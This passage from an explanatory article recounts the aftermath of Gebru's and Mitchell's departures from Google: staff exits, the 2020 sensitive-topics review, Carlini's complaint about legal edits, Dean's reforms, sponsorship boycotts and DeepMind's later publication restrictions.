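Baker's departure was announced on 2 February, but the letter and a tweet reproduced by Engadget both give the end of February as the leaving date. Engadget nevertheless reported that Hanna and Baker both left on 2 February. Coulter, in *Google has lost 2 ethical AI researchers to a research institute*, wrote more cautiously that they had revealed that day that they had quit.

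### Other departures

It is hard to say how many more people left because of the crisis. Engadget wrote that several employees had quit the Ethical AI team in protest in February 2021, but named none of them. This may refer to David Baker and Kannan, whose resignations became public that month. Input counted Bengio among "many" employees who left after the firings, without naming the others, while NBC Boston more cautiously reported that "at least a few" had cited Gebru's treatment.

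Nyalleng Moorosi, a senior researcher at DAIR, was one of the first employees of Google's research laboratory in Africa. Her biography on the DAIR website does not say why she left Google, and moving from Google to DAIR is not enough to show a connection to Gebru's and Mitchell's departures.

Hanna is still DAIR's director of research, and Dylan Baker is now its lead research engineer, according to DAIR's pages *Alex Hanna* and *Dylan Baker*. Bengio is still at Apple, as a senior director of machine learning research.

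## How did the crisis affect research at Google?

Google had tightened its control over research papers before Gebru left. The crisis made the extra checks public and pushed Dean's managers into promising clearer rules. Google later said it had made the process more consistent, but Hanna, who worked under it until 2022, said it was still arbitrary. The damage to Google's reputation among AI ethics researchers is easier to establish than any change in the number of papers it published.

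### The sensitive-topics review

Google routinely reviewed papers before publication for problems such as the disclosure of trade secrets. In 2020 the company added a "sensitive topics" review, asking researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before pursuing certain subjects. Three employees said the policy began in June, six months before Gebru's exit, according to Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020), a Reuters investigation.

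The list covered dozens of subjects, including face analysis, sentiment analysis (software that judges the feeling behind a text) and the sorting of people by race, gender or political affiliation. It also included China, Iran, Israel, religion, COVID-19, the oil industry, insurance, telecoms, home security, location data, self-driving vehicles and systems that recommend web content. Bias in Google's own services was also on the list, so the new policy must have applied to much of the Ethical AI team's ordinary work.

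Google said on an internal page that "seemingly inoffensive projects" increasingly raised ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues. Its managers had been nervous about fairness research for years. Simonite reports that they delayed Google's first paper on the subject, in 2016, for months while they debated whether to enter the discussion. Mitchell's first publication at the company was about making smile detection work equally well for people of different races and genders. She picked smiles partly because people like them, but she still had to go through rounds of meetings with lawyers.

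Reuters found three papers from 2020 in which Google had asked the authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. The clearest case is "What are you optimizing for?", about the systems that services such as YouTube use to choose what each person sees. A draft raised concerns that these systems could promote disinformation, discriminatory results and political polarisation. Shortly before publication, a senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", adding that they need not hide "the real challenges". The authors removed every reference to Google's products and replaced the warning with a statement that the systems can promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content".

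The change to a paper on understanding foreign languages was milder. One source said that reviewers had asked the authors to soften a reference to mistakes by Google Translate. The authors still disclosed using Google Translate and including a step to "review and fix inaccurate translations", so a careful reader could work out what had happened. The third paper, on language models that leak their training data, led to an open protest inside the company.

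Four researchers, including Mitchell, said they believed Google was starting to interfere with important studies of technology's harms. Mitchell called a ban on publishing for reasons unrelated to good peer review "a serious problem of censorship". Google declined to comment. Dean had said that month that his researchers had more than 1,000 projects in the past year. Three papers is a small number by comparison, but it is only the number Reuters could document. Reuters could not determine whether the Stochastic Parrots paper had gone through the sensitive-topics review, so the dispute over it is weak evidence about how the review worked.

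### Nicholas Carlini's email

"Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models" showed that a language model can reproduce text it learned from, including personal data and a page of a Harry Potter book. One employee described the paper's review as a "long-haul", and the researchers and reviewers exchanged more than 100 emails about it. A draft explained how such leaks could infringe copyright or break European privacy law, but the researchers removed that discussion before Google published the paper in December 2020.

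On 8 February 2021 Nicholas Carlini, one of the authors, sent hundreds of colleagues an email of about 1,200 words on what he called the lawyers' "deeply insidious" edits. Reuters saw the email, which listed these changes:

| In the authors' text | What the lawyers required |
|---|---|
| "concerns" | "considerations" |
| "dangers" | "risks" |
| "breach" and "sensitive" | Delete the words |
| References to Google technology | Delete them |
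| The finding that AI leaked copyrighted content | Delete it |

Carlini wrote that when academics call something worrying and a Google lawyer makes them change it "to sound nicer", this is "Big Brother stepping in". Google denied that its lawyers were trying to control the paper's tone. It said it had no issue with the topics but had edited the paper thoroughly because some legal terms were used inaccurately.

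Google's explanation fits some of the edits Carlini listed. "Breach" and "sensitive" have particular meanings in data protection law, and a lawyer could reasonably worry that using them would unintentionally accuse someone of an offence. But the explanation doesn't cover "concerns" and "dangers", which are ordinary words, or the deleted mentions of Google's technology. Removing a finding is more serious than either kind of edit because it withholds a result from readers. The paper did keep its central discovery, and the list is Carlini's own account, which anyone with both the draft and the published version could check.

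### The promised reform

In his memo of 19 February 2021, Dean conceded that the approval process had too many intersecting parts and that researchers could not always tell what Google considered sensitive. According to Bloomberg, he promised "a more unified, start-to-finish process" that would make clear who was accountable at each step. At a staff meeting that day, he said the sensitive-topics review "is and was confusing".

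Dean assigned Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor and senior research director who had joined Google from Uber five months earlier, to clarify the rules. Ghahramani told the meeting that Google needed to be comfortable with the "discomfort" of research that criticized the company. Johnson, the division's chief operating officer, said that teams were already trying out a questionnaire to assess each project's risks and guide its authors through review. Google would introduce it everywhere by the end of June, and she expected most papers to need no extra vetting.

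Researchers could learn early from a questionnaire of this kind whether lawyers would be involved, but it could not limit what the lawyers asked for. Dean's other changes strengthened the lawyers' position. According to Bloomberg, one of his February memos gave the legal department a permanent role in sensitive research, advising the research leaders who made the decisions. A Google source told Simonite that work on sensitive or commercial topics would also need more input from product teams. Some researchers thought lawyers were already too involved in their work. If Carlini's complaint was justified, the reform made the procedure easier to follow without fixing its main problem.

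Dean told the meeting that he wanted ethical AI research, for example on technology's environmental costs, but that he objected to citing data "off by close to a factor of a hundred" while ignoring better figures and Google's own efforts to cut emissions. Gebru defended the citation. Several people told Bloomberg that Dean had also asked the ethics researchers to bring solutions when they raised problems. Google said he meant that they should discuss existing remedies, not that they had to invent new ones.

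Dean's memo did not address whether the Ethical AI team could still examine the technologies in Google's own products. A study of pedestrians' skin tone that tested Waymo's software gives some indication. The study had resumed by April 2021 after Gebru's exit interrupted it, but Waymo was going to review the results and decide whether the researchers could publish them, so the conclusions might stay private.

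Google wrote in its progress report for 2021 that it had updated the research review "to increase consistency and transparency". But Hanna told Tech Brew in June 2022 that approval was "arbitrary" because a paper's reception varied enormously depending on the reviewer. She said Croak had encouraged the researchers to carry on with their work, but the "really arduous" approval process signaled the opposite. Google declined to tell Tech Brew whether it had changed anything.

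Refusing to answer that question was odd, since Google had already announced the change in its own report. Most likely, Google did change the forms and guidance, and researchers on the Ethical AI team noticed little difference in the results. Hanna left in February 2022, so she worked under the questionnaire for at most about seven months, and some of her complaints may predate it. Google could settle the matter by giving the same papers to two reviewers separately and publishing how often they agreed.

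### Conferences and grants

FAccT, the conference that had accepted the Stochastic Parrots paper, suspended Google's sponsorship a little over a week after Mitchell's dismissal. Michael Ekstrand, its sponsorship co-chair, told VentureBeat that having Google as a sponsor in 2021 "would not be in the best interests of the community". The organisers had a stake in the dispute, since Gebru had co-founded the organisation behind the conference and Mitchell was one of that year's programme chairs. They kept DeepMind, which had the same parent company as Google, as a sponsor.

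FAccT described the suspension of Google's sponsorship as a pause and said Google would be on "equal footing" with other organisations the following year, according to Times Higher Education's *Conference suspends Google sponsorship after ethics experts exit*. The change to the conference's rules has lasted longer. For 2022, ACM FAccT's *Statement Regarding Sponsorship and Financial Support* required every sponsor to have the Steering Committee's approval, a condition ACM FAccT had not listed for 2021. The later *Sponsorship Policy* keeps this requirement.

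Luke Stark, a University of Western Ontario researcher who studies AI's social effects, turned down a $60,000 Google grant. He had applied in December 2020, when he considered the Ethical AI team a "strong example" of what researchers inside a company could do. He told Simonite that as the field began to ask bigger questions, companies "became less able to coexist with internal critical research".

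On 10 May 2021 Black in AI, Queer in AI, and Widening NLP, three groups that support under-represented people in AI, ended their sponsorship relationship with Google. In a joint statement (2021), they condemned the dismissals of Gebru, Mitchell and the recruiter April Curley, and wrote that Google had set "a dangerous precedent" for what research and advocacy it would permit. None of the groups had refused a corporate sponsor before. Over the previous year Queer in AI had received $20,000 from Google and Widening NLP $15,000, according to The Next Web's *AI diversity groups snub future funding from Google over staff treatment* (2021).

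The groups set no end date. They said they could not reconcile Google's actions with their missions until it addressed the harm it had done, and they invited its leaders to meet. Neither their statement nor FAccT's policies show whether Google later resumed its sponsorship.

The known sums total $95,000, a trivial amount for Google but probably not for the people who gave it up. The refusals matter more as evidence of what outsiders thought. Stark's is especially useful because he had admired the Ethical AI team enough to apply for Google's money, then turned it down over how the company treated the team. Black in AI's decision is less surprising, since Gebru had co-founded the group.

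In an April 2021 paper, several founding editors of a new journal on AI ethics called for industry researchers to disclose who had vetted their work and how, and for corporate laboratories to set up channels for whistle-blowers. Savannah Thais, a Princeton researcher who contributed to the paper, said the editors had already been raising the issue but that Gebru's firing had "catapulted" it into the mainstream.

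That May, Dean admitted to CNET that Google had taken a "reputational hit" among people interested in AI ethics, Simonite reports. He spent most of the interview promoting Google's annual developer conference, where the company soon announced that large language models would become more central to its search engine and voice assistant. The damage to its reputation evidently did not slow Google's plans for the technology, which the Stochastic Parrots paper had criticised.

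### Did Google publish less?

In April 2021, a Google spokesman defended the company's record by telling Bloomberg that its responsible AI staff had produced "200+ publications in the last year alone". Dean had given almost the same figure the previous December, so most of those papers must have appeared before Gebru left or shortly afterwards. They show that Google's work on the subject extended well beyond the dozen people on the Ethical AI team, but they provide very little evidence of what happened to that work later.

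In its report for 2021, Google counted more than 500 papers on "responsible innovation" among the more than 3,300 it had published since 2018, or about 15%. If it counted the same kind of paper as Dean, and more than 200 of those came out in 2020, then roughly 300 came out in 2018, 2019 and 2021 combined, so the total for 2021 could have been higher or lower than for 2020. But Google may have used a different definition, in which case the two figures aren't comparable.

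The report's list of notable publications from 2021 includes work on the environmental impact of large models, which shows that Google had not barred research on the subject of the Stochastic Parrots paper. But a count of papers by subject doesn't distinguish those that defend Google's energy use from those that attack it.

Dean's approval rating on diversity fell to 62% among staff across his division, most of whom did other kinds of research. The fall suggests lower morale, which could reduce output if it drove researchers away, and Bloomberg found that some were interviewing for jobs elsewhere that April. But the rating measured opinion of one manager on one issue, so it cannot show whether researchers wrote fewer papers.

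A fair comparison would apply one definition of responsible AI research to Google's papers from several years before and after December 2020. It would need the same count for companies such as Microsoft and Meta, because a growing field can hide one company's decline. Much of what Google published in 2021 was work that researchers had begun under Gebru and Mitchell, so a drop might not appear until 2022 or later. By 2023 the merger with DeepMind had changed which papers belonged to which laboratory.

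The content of the papers matters at least as much as their number. Google could publish more tools for measuring bias every year while its researchers stopped writing critically about search or advertising. An employee with experience of the review told Simonite that resistance increased as research got closer to those two businesses. A good study would separate papers that criticize Google's products from papers that offer methods. It would also need the company's internal records, since published papers cannot show which projects reviewers blocked or which researchers never proposed because they expected trouble.

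### Publication rules since ChatGPT

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022, and Google, fearing for its search business, declared a "code red" (Nolan, 2026, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*). From then on Google had a strong reason for secrecy unrelated to Gebru, because a rival could turn its published research into a competing product.

By April 2025, Google DeepMind had introduced a stricter internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. The Financial Times first reported the changes, drawing on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Nolan (2026) writes in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that the purpose was to stop competitors from benefiting.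 DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies so its teams could keep contributing to the wider field.

The six-month embargo seems to have been a response to competition. Delaying a paper is valuable when it describes a technique that rivals could copy, but a paper on a product's flaws would still embarrass the company half a year later. The edits that Reuters documented in 2020 instead toned down criticism and removed legal risks, and none is known to have concealed a valuable technique.

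The tougher review is harder to attribute to one cause. Scientists told the Financial Times that it particularly affected work that could expose weaknesses in products and work that revealed commercially useful methods. The researchers in 2020 had also complained about efforts to protect products from criticism. This similarity in purpose does not show that DeepMind's managers based their rules on the sensitive-topics review. The rules may well cover some of the same people, though, since Pichai moved Google Research's Responsible AI teams into Google DeepMind in 2024.

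Tighter publication rules may have made it harder for DeepMind to attract researchers. Zeki Data, a company that tracks technical staff, found that DeepMind's share of research and advanced engineering hires across Europe, Africa and the Middle East was 49% in 2022–23 but only 18.6% three years later, in 2025–26. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, told Nolan that this decline coincided with the new rules. The figures don't show that the rules caused it, because over the same period rivals were offering a great deal of money and DeepMind was moving people from open-ended science to its Gemini models. When Google changed DeepMind's management in August 2026, a spokesperson told Nolan that the laboratory would keep its research autonomy, which does not necessarily include freedom to publish.

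The most recent dispute is over employment contracts. In November 2026, DeepMind staff in London objected to a non-disparagement agreement that forbids them to criticise the company. Dozens joined an internal discussion of it, and one told the Washington Post that its purpose was "to basically intimidate people" (Wilkins, 2026, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*). The agreement lasts for life, according to Breese (2026) in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*. That week, a Google executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce it against people who criticised Google after leaving. The concession does not cover research papers, which scientists still at DeepMind need the company's approval to publish.
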